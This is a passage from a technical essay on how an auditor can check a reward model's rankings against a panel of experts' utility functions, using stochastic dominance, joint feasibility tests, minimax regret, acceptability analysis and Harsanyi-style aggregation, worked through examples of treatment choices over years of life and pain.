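The average for 5 sure years is at least as high as R's in every row and at every other stopping point. This covers all concave functions because each is a positively weighted mixture of functions that rise in a straight line and then stop rising, or a limit of such mixtures. A's utility function counts all ten years equally, so A is indifferent, and by A's standard the model has only broken a tie. Every strictly risk-averse expert, including B and C, gives some weight to the earlier stopping points and prefers the 5 sure years, so the model is wrong by their standards.

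Neither R nor 3.5 sure years dominates the other, because R averages fewer years when years are counted only up to 2 or 5, and more when they are counted up to 10.

### Outcomes with several attributes

If one sure outcome is better than another on every attribute, it is better at every trade-off weight. For example, 8 years without pain is better than 6 years with pain. Gambles are harder to compare. For example, treatment P might give an even chance of 10 years without pain or 2 years with pain, while treatment Q gives an even chance of 10 years with pain or 3 years without.

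Q has the better distribution of years and the same 50% chance of freedom from pain, so it is better under every additive utility function that increases with years. But an expert may think that a year with pain is worth half a year without it, which multiplies the attributes instead of adding them. By that standard, P is worth an average of 5.5 pain-free years and Q only 4. Q can be at least as good as P under every utility function that increases in both attributes only if it is at least as likely as P to meet every target that stays met when either attribute improves. Q fails this test for the target "at least 10 years and no pain", which P meets half the time and Q never does. An auditor who compares attributes one at a time should therefore report that the finding covers only additive utility functions.

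If the experts share the additive formula given earlier and differ only in the trade-off weight w, the auditor needs to check only the highest and lowest weights. For example, 6 years without pain is better than 8 years with it at w = 0.8, as before, and at w = 0.6, where the utilities are 0.76 and 0.48. Expected utility is linear in w, so the option that is better at both weights is also better at every weight in between.

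### How many utility functions a finding covers

An auditor might claim that a model's verdict is wrong under every consulted expert's utility function, under every weighted average of those functions, or under every function in a whole class, such as all concave functions. Only the last claim covers experts who were not interviewed.

If all the experts consulted agree, then so do all weighted averages of their utilities. Let the average be u_w = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

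E[u_w(X)] − E[u_w(Y)] = Σ wᵢ × (E[uᵢ(X)] − E[uᵢ(Y)]).

If every expert prefers X, each difference on the right is positive, so the sum is too. Rescaling an expert's utilities only changes that expert's effective weight, so the experts don't need to be on a common scale. The converse also holds. If every weighted average of the experts' utilities favors X, then every expert prefers X, because for each expert there is an average that gives that expert all the weight. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) states a general version of this equivalence for sets of utility functions.

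A preference shared by all the experts consulted doesn't necessarily hold for every increasing, concave utility function. A, B and C all prefer R to half a year for certain, but an expert with the utility function (x/10)^0.2, which is in the same class, prefers the half-year by 0.55 to 0.50. C prefers R by only 0.03, while the noise in the earlier example had a standard deviation of 0.12, so an auditor would need to question C repeatedly to support even the claim that C agrees.

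The claim doesn't cover other experts, even those whose risk attitudes lie between those of the experts consulted. Suppose treatment G gives an 82% chance of 1 year, a 13% chance of 10 years and a 5% chance of 0, and treatment H gives a 70% chance of 3 years and a 30% chance of 0.

| Utility function | Expected utility of G | Expected utility of H | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/10 (A) | 0.212 | 0.210 | G |
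| (x/10)^0.75 | 0.276 | 0.284 | H |
| (x/10)^0.5 (B) | 0.389 | 0.383 | G |
| (x/10)^0.25 (C) | 0.591 | 0.518 | G |

An expert with the utility function (x/10)^0.75 is more cautious than A and less cautious than B, yet disagrees with A, B and C. A has reason to prefer G for its higher average, and C has reason to prefer G for its lower risk of immediate death, but the expert in between finds neither advantage large enough. This expert's function is therefore not a weighted average of the other three. Checking the two extremes is enough when experts differ in the trade-off weights of the additive formula, but not when they differ in risk attitude and both options are gambles.

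### A set of utility functions as the standard

A panel that endorses only its unanimous verdicts leaves some pairs of options unranked, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires a complete ranking, doesn't apply. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory for finding a single utility function that agrees with every verdict an incomplete ranking gives. One of its theorems was false as first stated, and Aumann (1964) corrected it. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions define the ranking, as they do when a panel's experts each rank options by expected utility and the panel endorses only their unanimous verdicts.

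A single utility function can't show where the panel was divided. For example, the plain average of A's, B's and C's utilities is 0.57 for 3.5 sure years and 0.50 for R. This average is consistent with all the panel's unanimous verdicts, but it also ranks the sure years above R, and A disagrees with that ranking.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid this loss by keeping a whole set U of utility functions. One option ranks at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set agrees:

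X ≽ Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for all u in U.

Suppose one gamble ranks at least as high as another exactly when every utility function in a set U gives it at least as high an expected utility. "Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom" proves that a ranking of gambles has this form if and only if it is transitive, ranks each gamble as at least as good as itself, and satisfies independence and a continuity condition. The proof requires the outcomes to form a compact set, such as the range from 0 to 10 years. The set U is unique up to adding functions that change no verdict, namely positively weighted sums of its members, constants, and limits of these.

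All the standards discussed so far have this form. U contains every increasing function for first-order dominance, every increasing concave function for second-order dominance, and just three functions for the panel. An auditor can therefore use a set as the audit standard, and count a model's preference for Y over X as an error when every function in the set prefers X. (This assumes that the experts accept the same probabilities, since agreement can also rest on opposite forecasts.)

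A reward model gives each response a number, so it ranks pairs that the set leaves unranked. That isn't a fault in itself, but the ranking may come from how developers collect the data. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that annotators usually have to choose one of two responses, even if they can't compare them. They prove that such a person will look irrational to a system that learns from the choices, because the person may pick at random and reverse the choice later. Some of the inconsistency in the kidney studies may have had this cause. An auditor can test for incomparability by improving one option slightly. If an expert considers two treatments equally good, an extra month from one should make the expert prefer it. If the expert still can't choose, the treatments are probably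 incomparable for that expert rather than tied.

An expert's indecision also complicates unanimity. Suppose A and B prefer treatment X to treatment Y, and C can't compare them. The panel doesn't unanimously prefer X, but no expert considers Y at least as good as X. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study the principle that the group then shouldn't consider Y at least as good as X. They represent each member by a set of utility functions and assume that all the functions agree on at least one pair of outcomes. The principle then holds exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each member's set, the group's own set includes some weighted sum of the functions picked. An auditor who accepts this principle can criticise a reward model that ranks Y above X, but should report that C reserved judgement.

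### Checking verdicts jointly

Suppose a reward model ranks R above 3.5 sure years, and ranks a sure half-year above an even chance of 5 years or 0. A agrees with the first ranking, and C agrees with the second. An auditor who checked each ranking separately would find an expert who agrees with it, but the following table shows that no expert agrees with both. A positive number means that the expert agrees with the model, and its size is the difference in expected utility.

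| Expert | R over 3.5 sure years | Half a year over "5 or 0" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| B | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| C | −0.27 | +0.05 | −0.22 |

All three totals are negative, so the total for any weighted average of the experts' utilities is also negative. Under any such average, at least one of the model's verdicts is therefore wrong.

No increasing concave utility function supports both verdicts. To prove this, set u(0) = 0 and let v = u(3.5), which is positive.

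1. If R is better than 3.5 sure years, then 0.5 × u(10) > v, so u(10) > 2v. Utility therefore rises by more than v over the 6.5 years from 3.5 to 10, or by more than 2v/13 per year on average.
2. A concave function rises at least as fast earlier on. It therefore rises by more than 2v/13 per year from 3.5 to 5 years, which gives u(5) > v + 3v/13 = 16v/13. It also does so from 0.5 to 3.5 years, which gives u(0.5) < v − 6v/13 = 7v/13.
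3. If half a year is better than an even chance of 5 years or 0, then u(0.5) > 0.5 × u(5) > 8v/13. This contradicts u(0.5) < 7v/13.

The proof holds only for concave utility functions. An increasing function with u(0) = 0, u(0.5) = 0.2, u(3.5) = 0.3, u(5) = 0.38 and u(10) = 1 agrees with both verdicts, since R has a higher expected utility than 3.5 sure years (0.50 to 0.30), and half a year has a higher one than "5 or 0" (0.20 to 0.19). This function rises steeply at first, flattens, and then steepens again. Someone could have this utility function if they badly wanted to live another six months to see a grandchild born, and after that cared mostly about living a full decade. The auditor can report that the model contradicts every expert who is never risk-seeking, but not that its preferences are incoherent.

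The combination would also leave patients worse off by a risk-averse standard. If half the patients face each choice, the model's recommendations give a quarter of them 10 years, half of them six months and a quarter nothing. The rejected options would give half of them 3.5 years, a quarter 5 years and a quarter nothing, raising the average from 2.75 years to 3. Taken together, the rejected options second-order dominate the recommended ones. Border (1992), in *Revealed preference, stochastic dominance, and the expected utility hypothesis*, proves more generally that either choices fit expected utility or, for some probabilities of facing each choice, they are dominated in advance.

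The same patients show that an auditor who accepts any verdict that at least one expert supports can end up with a ranking that isn't transitive. Starting from the rejected options, A would support replacing 3.5 sure years with R for the first half of the patients. C would then support replacing "5 or 0" with six months for the other half. But no expert supports the two changes together. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, characterises a broad family of rankings that includes this one. Rankings in the family treat each gamble as at least as good as itself and satisfy independence, but they needn't be transitive.

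### The general test

With many verdicts, a computer can do the joint check as a linear feasibility problem, which asks whether any set of numbers satisfies a list of linear inequalities. The unknowns are the utilities of the outcomes x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ that appear in the questions, with u(x₀) = 0 and u(xₙ) = 1. If the model prefers a gamble with probabilities pⱼ to one with probabilities qⱼ, the utilities must satisfy

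Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × u(xⱼ) ≥ m.

Further inequalities define the class. For increasing functions, each utility must be at least as high as the one before it. For concave functions, the slope between neighbouring outcomes must not increase. The auditor then computes the largest margin m that satisfies all the inequalities. If m is positive, some function in the class supports all the verdicts; otherwise, none does. To test only weighted averages of the experts' utilities, the auditor makes the experts' weights the unknowns instead.

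The best margin also measures how serious a conflict is. In the example with A, B and C, the best average gives A 48% of the weight and C 52%, but still contradicts both verdicts by about 0.07 on the 0–1 scale. A best margin of −0.001 would be much weaker evidence, since a small change in the wording of one question might remove the conflict.

The same test works for outcomes with several attributes. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use such inequalities to build a reward function as a weighted sum of features. Each preference a person states rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and the next question cuts the remaining region roughly in half. An auditor can replace the person's answers with the reward model's rankings, but to find conflicts, the auditor also needs to include questions whose answers are implied by earlier ones. Shi and Knox's questions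 can't reveal a conflict because each one cuts through the remaining region, so either answer leaves some weights possible.

For example, suppose a model prefers 8 years with pain to 6 years without it, and 3 years without pain to 9 years with it. An expert with w = 0.9 agrees with the first choice, and an expert with w = 0.5 agrees with the second. But 9 years with pain should be better than 8 with pain, and 6 years without pain should be better than 3 without, so these preferences and the model's choices form a cycle. No utility function that increases with years, additive or not, fits both choices. If the model gives each outcome a single score, it must score a longer life below a shorter one with the same amount of pain, although the auditor never asked it to compare two such lives.

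### Choices that dominance can't settle

The share of pairs that dominance settles can overstate its usefulness. There are 66 options that give an even chance of two whole numbers of years from 0 to 10, counting sure outcomes as gambles with two equal results. They form 2,145 pairs. First-order dominance settles 77% of these pairs, and second-order dominance settles 91%. But in many of the pairs, one option is so clearly worse that no physician would consider it. An auditor who drew questions from this list could report that a model agrees with every risk-averse expert on nine-tenths of them, but would have learned little about the choices patients face.

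Many of those choices involve risking early death for a chance at a longer life. If an operation carries any risk of immediate death and the alternative carries none, the operation can't dominate, however great its benefit. For example, a 99.9% chance of living 10 years doesn't second-order dominate a certain 5 years, because a concave utility function that gives no value to years beyond the fifth ranks the certain option higher. So in these choices, second-order dominance can show that a model is wrong to rank the riskier option higher, but never that it is wrong to rank the safer one higher.

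To detect excessive caution, the auditor has to exclude extreme utility functions. C prefers this operation by 0.999 to 0.84, and anyone less risk-averse than C prefers a gamble to a sure outcome whenever C does. A model that rejects the operation is therefore wrong by the standard of everyone no more risk-averse than C. When both options are gambles, as with G and H, checking C alone isn't enough. The auditor can instead use Jack Meyer's 1977 test, which covers all utility functions whose risk aversion lies within stated limits. Excluding functions makes the finding depend on where the auditor sets the limit. If that limit comes from C's answers, errors in eliciting C's utilities can again affect the finding.

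### Experts who depart from expected utility

Real choices don't always follow these rules. In *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, Bruner (2007) gave subjects ten choices between two lotteries with equal averages, one of which second-order dominated the other. Among risk-averse subjects, 76% chose the dominant lottery at least seven times, as did 96% of very risk-averse subjects. Someone choosing at random would do so only 17% of the time. The rule therefore describes most of these people fairly well, but one contrary answer from an expert is poor evidence against it.

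Quah (2025) and co-authors tested all the conditions of expected utility theory on each subject separately. For the vast majority of subjects, departures from independence were small relative to departures from completeness and transitivity, from first-order dominance, or from both. This gives some support to using expected utility in an audit, since its critics have most often attacked the independence condition. But it also means that experts may sometimes choose a first-order dominated option. An auditor can show them the comparison again and ask whether they stand by their answer. If they call it a mistake, the same choice by a reward model still counts as an error.

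An expert who misweighs probabilities may reject a second-order verdict even on reflection. For example, a 1% chance of 10 years, with nothing otherwise, has the same average as a sure 0.1 years (about five weeks), so the sure option second-order dominates. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates imply that people treat a 1% chance as if it were about 5.5%. An expert who did so and had the concave utility function (x/10)^0.75 would prefer the gamble, valuing it at 0.055 and the sure option at 0.032. The verdict that R is better than "8 or 0" doesn't have this weakness, because the two gambles have the same probabilities and any positive weight on the 50% chance favours R.

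The joint check also depends on the weight π that experts give the better outcome when its chance is 50%. The proof still holds with π in place of 0.5 as long as π is at most 0.6, so it covers an expert who treats 50% as 42%, as in the earlier example with B, but not one who treats it as 70%. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, developed a procedure for testing choices without assuming a particular curve. It covers both expected utility and rank-dependent utility, which allows people to misweigh probabilities in this way. An auditor who expects the experts to misweigh probabilities could apply the procedure to the model's verdicts and report a conflict only if no rank-dependent utility with a concave curve and a plausible π fits those verdicts.

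## Findings that depend on risk attitude or trade-off weights

Neither R nor 3.5 sure years dominates the other, so an auditor can't simply report that a reward model is wrong to prefer R. The auditor can still report for which experts it is wrong. In the running example, every expert has a utility function of the form u(x) = (x/10)^a, where a is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C, and a smaller a means more caution. R has an expected utility of 0.5 for all of them, so the sure years are better when

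0.35^a > 0.5, that is, when a < ln 0.5 / ln 0.35 ≈ 0.66.

The finding that the model is wrong to prefer R therefore holds for B and C but not for A. It also applies to physicians the auditor never interviewed, if a curve of this form describes them.

### Stating the condition

Physicians don't know their own value of a, but they can say how many sure years would be as good as R. The condition is then that this number, R's certainty equivalent, is below 3.5 years, whatever the shape of the curve.

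The shape of the utility curve does matter if the auditor infers an expert's answer from a different question. Suppose an expert says that an even chance of 5 years or 0 is as good as 2 sure years. If the expert has a power curve, an even chance of any prize or 0 is worth 40% of the prize, so R is worth 4 years and the model is right to prefer it. An exponential curve, u(x) = 1 − e^(−cx), can fit the same answer, but R is then worth only 3.1 years and the model is wrong to prefer it. The auditor should therefore ask directly about the choices that a finding depends on.

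The threshold also depends on the chance of success. If that chance is p instead of 50%, the sure years are better when a is below ln p / ln 0.35, which is 0.87 at p = 40% and 0.49 at p = 60%. If the experts dispute the chance of success, the finding has to include both p and a.

Some findings have two thresholds. Treatment H from the previous section is better than treatment G only when a is between about 0.55 and 0.97, a range that lies between A and B. To find such ranges, the auditor has to calculate the preference for every value of a, not just for those of the experts interviewed.

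### Trade-off weights

The same method works for experts who weigh attributes differently. Suppose that treatment X gives 6 years with 90% of days free of pain, and treatment Y gives 8 years with 30% of days free of pain. If the scale for years runs from 0 to 10, X scores (0.6, 0.9) and Y scores (0.8, 0.3). With a weight of w on years and 1 − w on freedom from pain, Y is better when

0.2w > 0.6(1 − w), that is, when w > 0.75.

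Two more experts, E and F, have weights of 0.8 and 0.5. E prefers Y by 0.70 to 0.66, and F prefers X by 0.75 to 0.55. A model that ranks Y higher is right by E's standard but wrong by F's.

In general, if Y is ahead by d₁ on the first attribute and X is ahead by d₂ on the second, the threshold is d₂/(d₁ + d₂). The threshold depends on the scales used for the attributes. If the scale for years ended at 20 instead of 10, both scores for years would halve and the threshold would rise to 0.86. E's preferences would not change, but the weight that represents them would rise to 0.89. An expert who says that years matter "80%" may have no particular scale in mind, so inferring the weight from choices is safer.

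### How much each expert loses

From a conditional finding, a developer can learn which experts would object to the model's choice, but not how much each would lose. The following table gives each expert's regret (the loss in expected utility), converted into certainty-equivalent years.

| Option chosen | Loss for A | Loss for B | Loss for C | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1.0 | 2.875 | 2.875 |
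| 3.5 sure years | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest loss is smallest, which here is the 3.5 sure years.

Certainty-equivalent years have a clear meaning for each expert. C would be as well off with 2.875 fewer sure years as with R, whatever the scale of C's utility function. But a loss of one year isn't equally bad for every expert, or even for the same expert at different starting points. A drop from 3.5 years to 0.625 lowers C's utility by 0.27, while an equal drop from 10 years to 7.125 lowers it by only 0.08.

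The choice of unit can change which option minimax regret recommends. Suppose the options are 1 sure year or an even chance of 4 years or 0. B is indifferent. Measured in years, C's regret from the gamble is 0.75 and A's regret from the sure year is 1, so the rule picks the gamble. On the 0–1 utility scale, C's regret from the gamble is 0.16 and A's from the sure year is 0.10, so the rule picks the sure year. Deciding whether A's and C's losses are equally important requires a judgement about how to compare people, which neither unit provides. An auditor who uses minimax regret should state the unit and check whether the other one gives the same answer.

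Another objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change the result even if nobody chooses that option. Suppose a new treatment T gives a 25% chance of 28 years and otherwise 0, and the experts' curves continue in the same way beyond 10 years. T is worth 7 years to A, 1.75 to B and 0.11 to C. The largest loss to any expert is now 3.5 years for the sure option (to A), 3.39 for T (to C) and 2.875 for R (to C). Minimax regret therefore switches from the sure years to R, although no expert's opinion of either has changed.

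Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, acknowledge this objection and note that many consider minimax regret too cautious. They defend the rule for a different purpose, helping a system choose for one user whose utility function it only partly knows. In their experiments, a few well-chosen questions reduced the largest possible regret to very low levels, so the rule's caution did little harm. That defence doesn't apply to a panel, because further questions can teach an auditor more about B's curve but can't reduce the difference between A and C. An auditor can use minimax regret to find the choice that no expert would object to very strongly, but a model isn't at fault just because it chooses differently.

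### Using regret to choose questions

The original use of the rule is still helpful when an auditor is interviewing a single expert. Boutilier and colleagues start with the set U of all utility functions that fit the expert's answers so far. They compute

MMR(U) = min over x of [ max over u in U and x′ of ( u(x′) − u(x) ) ],

where x is the option chosen and x′ is an alternative. If the result is small enough, the system recommends the best x. Otherwise it asks another question to narrow down U.

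Suppose an auditor knows only that B's utility for 3.5 sure years is between 0.4 and 0.8. R has an expected utility of 0.5, so choosing R could lose B up to 0.3 in utility, and choosing the sure years could lose up to 0.1. The auditor could split the interval in half by offering B the sure years or a 60% chance of 10 years. B's true utility is 0.59, so B would take the gamble. That leaves an interval from 0.4 to 0.6, which doesn't settle whether the sure years are better than R. If the auditor offered a 50% chance instead, B would take the sure years. The remaining interval, 0.5 to 0.8, is wider, but the sure years are better than R throughout it. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) describes a method that chooses standard-gamble questions by how much the possible answers would reduce regret. The method can stop with certainty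 once one option is best under every utility function that remains.

That certainty depends on B's answers being accurate. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) criticises minimax-regret methods for assuming perfect feedback, since people give imprecise and contradictory answers. If the noise in B's utilities has a standard deviation of 0.12, as in the earlier example, B would answer the decisive question wrongly about 23% of the time, and the method would then report zero regret for the wrong option. Taking the majority of five independent answers would reduce this error rate to about 8%.

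Repeating questions doesn't help if B misweighs probabilities the same way each time. Hines and Larson (2010) show that minimax-regret methods can fail when people depart from expected utility. If B demanded too high a chance of success in standard gambles, as in the earlier example, the method could permanently exclude B's true utility function from U.

### The share of weights that supports a verdict

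Another way to handle a disputed verdict is to calculate how many of the possible weights support it. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, introduced stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis for group decisions in which the members don't state their preferences. A computer draws many sets of weights at random and ranks the options under each. An option's acceptability index is the share of draws in which it comes first, and *SMAA-2* (2001) extended the analysis to every other rank. For two options, the pairwise winning index is

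p(Y, X) = ∫ f(w) dw, taken over the weights w at which Y is better than X,

where f is the assumed distribution of weights. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, Y's index is 0.25 and X's is 0.75. The method also reports the average weights among the draws that favour each option. For Y this is 0.875 on years, and for X it is 0.375. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes this as an inverse perspective, because it starts from a ranking and finds the weights that would justify it. An auditor can use it to describe the kind of expert who would agree with the model.

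The index of 0.25 is the share of the range of possible weights in which Y is preferred, not the share of physicians who prefer Y or the probability that Y is better. It depends on how the auditor draws the weights. If the scale for years ends at 20, equally likely weights give Y an index of only 0.14, although the treatments and the possible preferences are the same. If physicians' weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 69% of physicians prefer Y when the curve is centred on 0.8, but fewer than 1% do when it is centred on 0.5.

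Analysts who know nothing about the weights often treat all possible weights as equally probable. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies the method to country rankings, describes this option. Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen (1999), in *A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing among different development patterns*, used acceptability analysis to compare plans for Helsinki's cargo harbour, and explained that it was meant for cases where decision-makers' preferences are unavailable. An auditor who has interviewed experts has this information, and replacing it with an arbitrary distribution makes the result worse.

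Risk attitudes cause a more serious problem, because the auditor has to draw whole utility curves at random. In *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, Dias and Vetschera (2019) examine a simple method that draws random numbers, sorts them and assigns them in order to the outcomes. They show that the resulting curves tend to be concave if most of the outcomes are near the bottom of the scale, and convex if most are near the top. This could greatly affect an audit. In each row of the following table, the method draws utilities for six outcomes, and the last column gives the share of the resulting curves that rank 3.5 sure years above R.

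| Outcomes in the audit (years) | Share that prefers 3.5 sure years to R |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3.5, 10 | 94% |
| 0, 3.5, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 6% |

R, the sure years and the experts are the same in every row. Dias and Vetschera propose drawing the utility at the middle of the range first, then at the middle of each half, and so on, which greatly reduced the bias in their simulations. They can also restrict the draws to concave curves for decision-makers known to be risk-averse. But even an unbiased sample of possible curves does not measure how curves are distributed among physicians.

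Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, also question equal probabilities. They use a person's stated preferences to find a reference utility function, then give less probability to functions farther from it. This is reasonable for one expert, whose true function is probably near the estimate. For a panel, it would give the most probability to functions near a central compromise and the least to A's and C's, though A and C may be just as sure of their views as B. The auditor can avoid this by estimating a distribution for each expert and reporting the results side by side.

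### An audit report with three verdicts

An auditor can sort a model's preferences into those that are errors for all the experts, those that are errors under stated conditions, and those where no error was found. Arcidiacono and colleagues describe a similar distinction in robust ordinal regression. An option is necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under every utility function that fits the available information, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under at least one.

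| Model's preference | Verdict | When it is an error | Loss for A | Loss for B | Loss for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8 years or 0" over R | Error for all | Whenever more years are better | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| R over 3.5 sure years | Error under stated conditions | If R is worth less than 3.5 years | 0 | 1.0 | 2.875 |
| R over half a year | No error found | If R is worth less than 0.5 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

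The auditor should state the condition in the third row even though no expert on the panel meets it, because it would matter to a physician more cautious than C. For errors in the first category, the auditor should also state whether "all" means the experts interviewed or everyone in a class, such as everyone who prefers more years.

The thresholds in the table are exact if the experts accept the stated probabilities, but the auditor can't be certain which side of them each expert is on. Suppose B's answers about R vary with a standard deviation of 1 year when the question is repeated. After a single answer of 2.5 years, the 95% confidence interval is 0.5 to 4.5 years, which includes the threshold of 3.5. If four independent answers average 2.5 years, the interval is 1.52 to 3.48, which just excludes the threshold, so the auditor can conclude that the model errs by B's standard. The number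 of answers needed is about (1.96 × s/d)², where s is the standard deviation of the expert's answers and d is the distance from the threshold. C's value for R is 0.125 years above the threshold in the third row, so even if C's answers have a standard deviation of only 0.25 years, the auditor needs about 16 of them. With fewer, the report should describe C's position on that comparison as unclear.

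More answers won't correct a biased elicitation method, so the auditor should also check whether the result depends on the method. For B, the three methods compared earlier gave a = 0.15, 0.40 and 0.50. All are below 0.66, so the finding about 3.5 sure years holds for B under all three. If the alternative to R were 2 sure years, the threshold would be 0.43. The standard-gamble and certainty-equivalent answers would then imply that B prefers the sure years, but the trade-off answers would imply a preference for R.

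To report an error for every expert consulted, the auditor has to show that each one is on the same side of the threshold. If each test has at most a 5% chance of putting an expert on the wrong side, the combined claim also has at most a 5% chance of being a false alarm, because a false alarm requires the test of every dissenting expert to be wrong. But an auditor who checks 100 of the model's preferences makes 100 such claims and needs a stricter limit. Noise has the opposite effect on the third category, since an auditor who asks too few questions will find few errors. The report should therefore say how large a loss the audit could have detected.

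### What an overall score leaves out

A single number that summarises the model's divergence from the panel can hide whether the experts agree that the model is wrong. Suppose one model recommends R over 3.5 sure years, and another recommends 2.2 sure years when 3.5 are available. The average loss for A, B and C is about 1.3 years in both cases. The second model is wrong by every expert's standard, so correcting it would please the whole panel. Correcting the first would make it better for B and C but worse for A, so the developer would have to decide whose risk attitude should govern.

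An overall score also reveals little about what caused a divergence. In the robot simulations by Tung and colleagues, for example, a high regret figure alone couldn't show whether a learned reward function put the wrong value on a collision or reflected the user's attitude to rare events. An auditor could distinguish the two by testing sure outcomes and gambles separately and reporting a result for each.

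### When a disputed score changes no decision

A, B and C all reject R when the alternative is 6 sure years, and all accept it when the alternative is half a year. They disagree about the choice only when the alternative is worth between 0.625 and 5 sure years. As with the earlier model that valued R at 3.4 years, an inaccurate score may not change any choice that patients actually face.

In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) provide some evidence that many scores are unimportant in this sense. They randomly generated 20 decision problems, each with ten situations and five possible actions, and a simulated user answered questions about the 50 unknown rewards. When the questions focused on rewards that could affect the best plan, the method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average. The ranges of possible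 rewards still had 68% of their original total width when questioning ended. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, the method asked about only 12% of the rewards before regret fell almost to zero. The simulated users made no mistakes, so real experts would need more questions. An auditor could still start with the scores that affect a decision and leave other disputes unresolved.

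If a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, only the order of the scores matters. In training, the size of the gaps between scores can also matter. A common method rewards the AI system for high scores but penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the system gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, increasing the gap between two responses' scores from 1 to 3 makes the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one about 7.4 times as high, even though the order of the scores stays the same. Experts who agree that 6 sure years are better than R, but not by how much, may therefore disagree about how often the trained system should recommend R.

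## Combining several utility functions into one standard

A report that sorts errors by expert shows a developer who would object to each of the model's choices, but the developer still has to train one system. For that purpose a panel can combine its members' utilities into a pooled utility function, usually a weighted sum,

U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

Good mathematical arguments support this form, but they don't specify the weights, which can determine whether a reward model passes the audit.

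### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions if each member ranks gambles by expected utility, the group does too, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is.

1. List each option's expected utility for every member. If two options have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list.
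2. Take an even chance of two options. Each member's expected utility for it is halfway between those for the two options, and so is the group's. The formula that turns lists into group utilities must therefore give the midpoint of two results for the midpoint of two lists. A formula with any curvature would fail this test, which leaves only weighted sums (plus a constant).

So far the weights could be negative, but stronger versions of unanimity restrict them (Nascimento 2026, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*). If the group must rank X at least as high as Y whenever every member does, the weights can all be chosen to be zero or positive. If the group must also prefer X to Y whenever some member does and no member prefers Y, they can all be chosen to be positive.

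Both steps assume that all the experts assign the same probabilities to the outcomes, as they do when a question states the probabilities and they accept them.

### Keeney's axioms

Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, reached the same formula from another direction. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies five conditions that look reasonable. Keeney restated the conditions for utilities, which contain information about strength of preference that rankings lack:

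- The rule gives a result for every possible set of members' utilities.
- If an option's utility rises for some members and falls for none, a group that already preferred the option still does.
- Removing an option leaves the group's utilities for the other options unchanged, apart from their origin and unit.
- For any two options, some set of members' utilities would make the group prefer the first.
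- No member always gets their way regardless of the others.

When outcomes are certain, many rules satisfy all five conditions. The group's utility only has to rise with the utilities of at least two members and never fall when anyone's rises, so a rule could add the utilities or, if they are positive, multiply them. When outcomes are uncertain, Keeney requires the rule to turn the members' expected utilities into an expected utility for the group. This leaves only weighted sums with positive weights for at least two members.

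A later theorem covers members who also assign different probabilities. It assumes that the group's preferences over its members' expected utilities satisfy an independence condition, which roughly means that how the group trades off some members' expected utilities can't depend on the levels of the others'. It doesn't assume unanimity, or that the group obeys expected utility theory. The theorem implies that the group's value for an action is a weighted average of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own probabilities. The group still has to choose the weights.

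### Experts who judge for other people

Keeney finds the weights by comparing changes in different members' utilities. Suppose whoever decides for the group thinks that raising the first member's utility from 0 to 0.6 would be as good as raising the second's from 0 to 1. The second member's weight is then 60% of the first's, which gives weights of 0.625 and 0.375. If no outsider decides, the members have to agree on these comparisons themselves, and Keeney accepts that they may fail to.

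Such questions are hard but meaningful when the members are the people affected, because the utilities then describe how well each person's life goes. They make much less sense for a panel of physicians. Raising A's utility from 0 to 1 is the same event as raising B's from 0 to 1, because in both cases the patient lives 10 years instead of 0. This doesn't justify equal weights, because the same reasoning would also recommend equal weights if a utility of 1 stood for 40 years instead of 10, and the two recommendations conflict, as the next example shows.

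Other reasons for choosing weights also change when the utility functions represent experts' views rather than people's interests. Two patients with identical interests count twice because there are two people to benefit, but it isn't obvious that a view shared by two physicians should count twice, since they may have had the same teacher. An auditor could weight views by how common they are in the profession or among patients, but these are different standards. Reliability is a good reason to give one expert's forecasts more weight, but a physician who forecasts well doesn't necessarily have a better attitude to risk.

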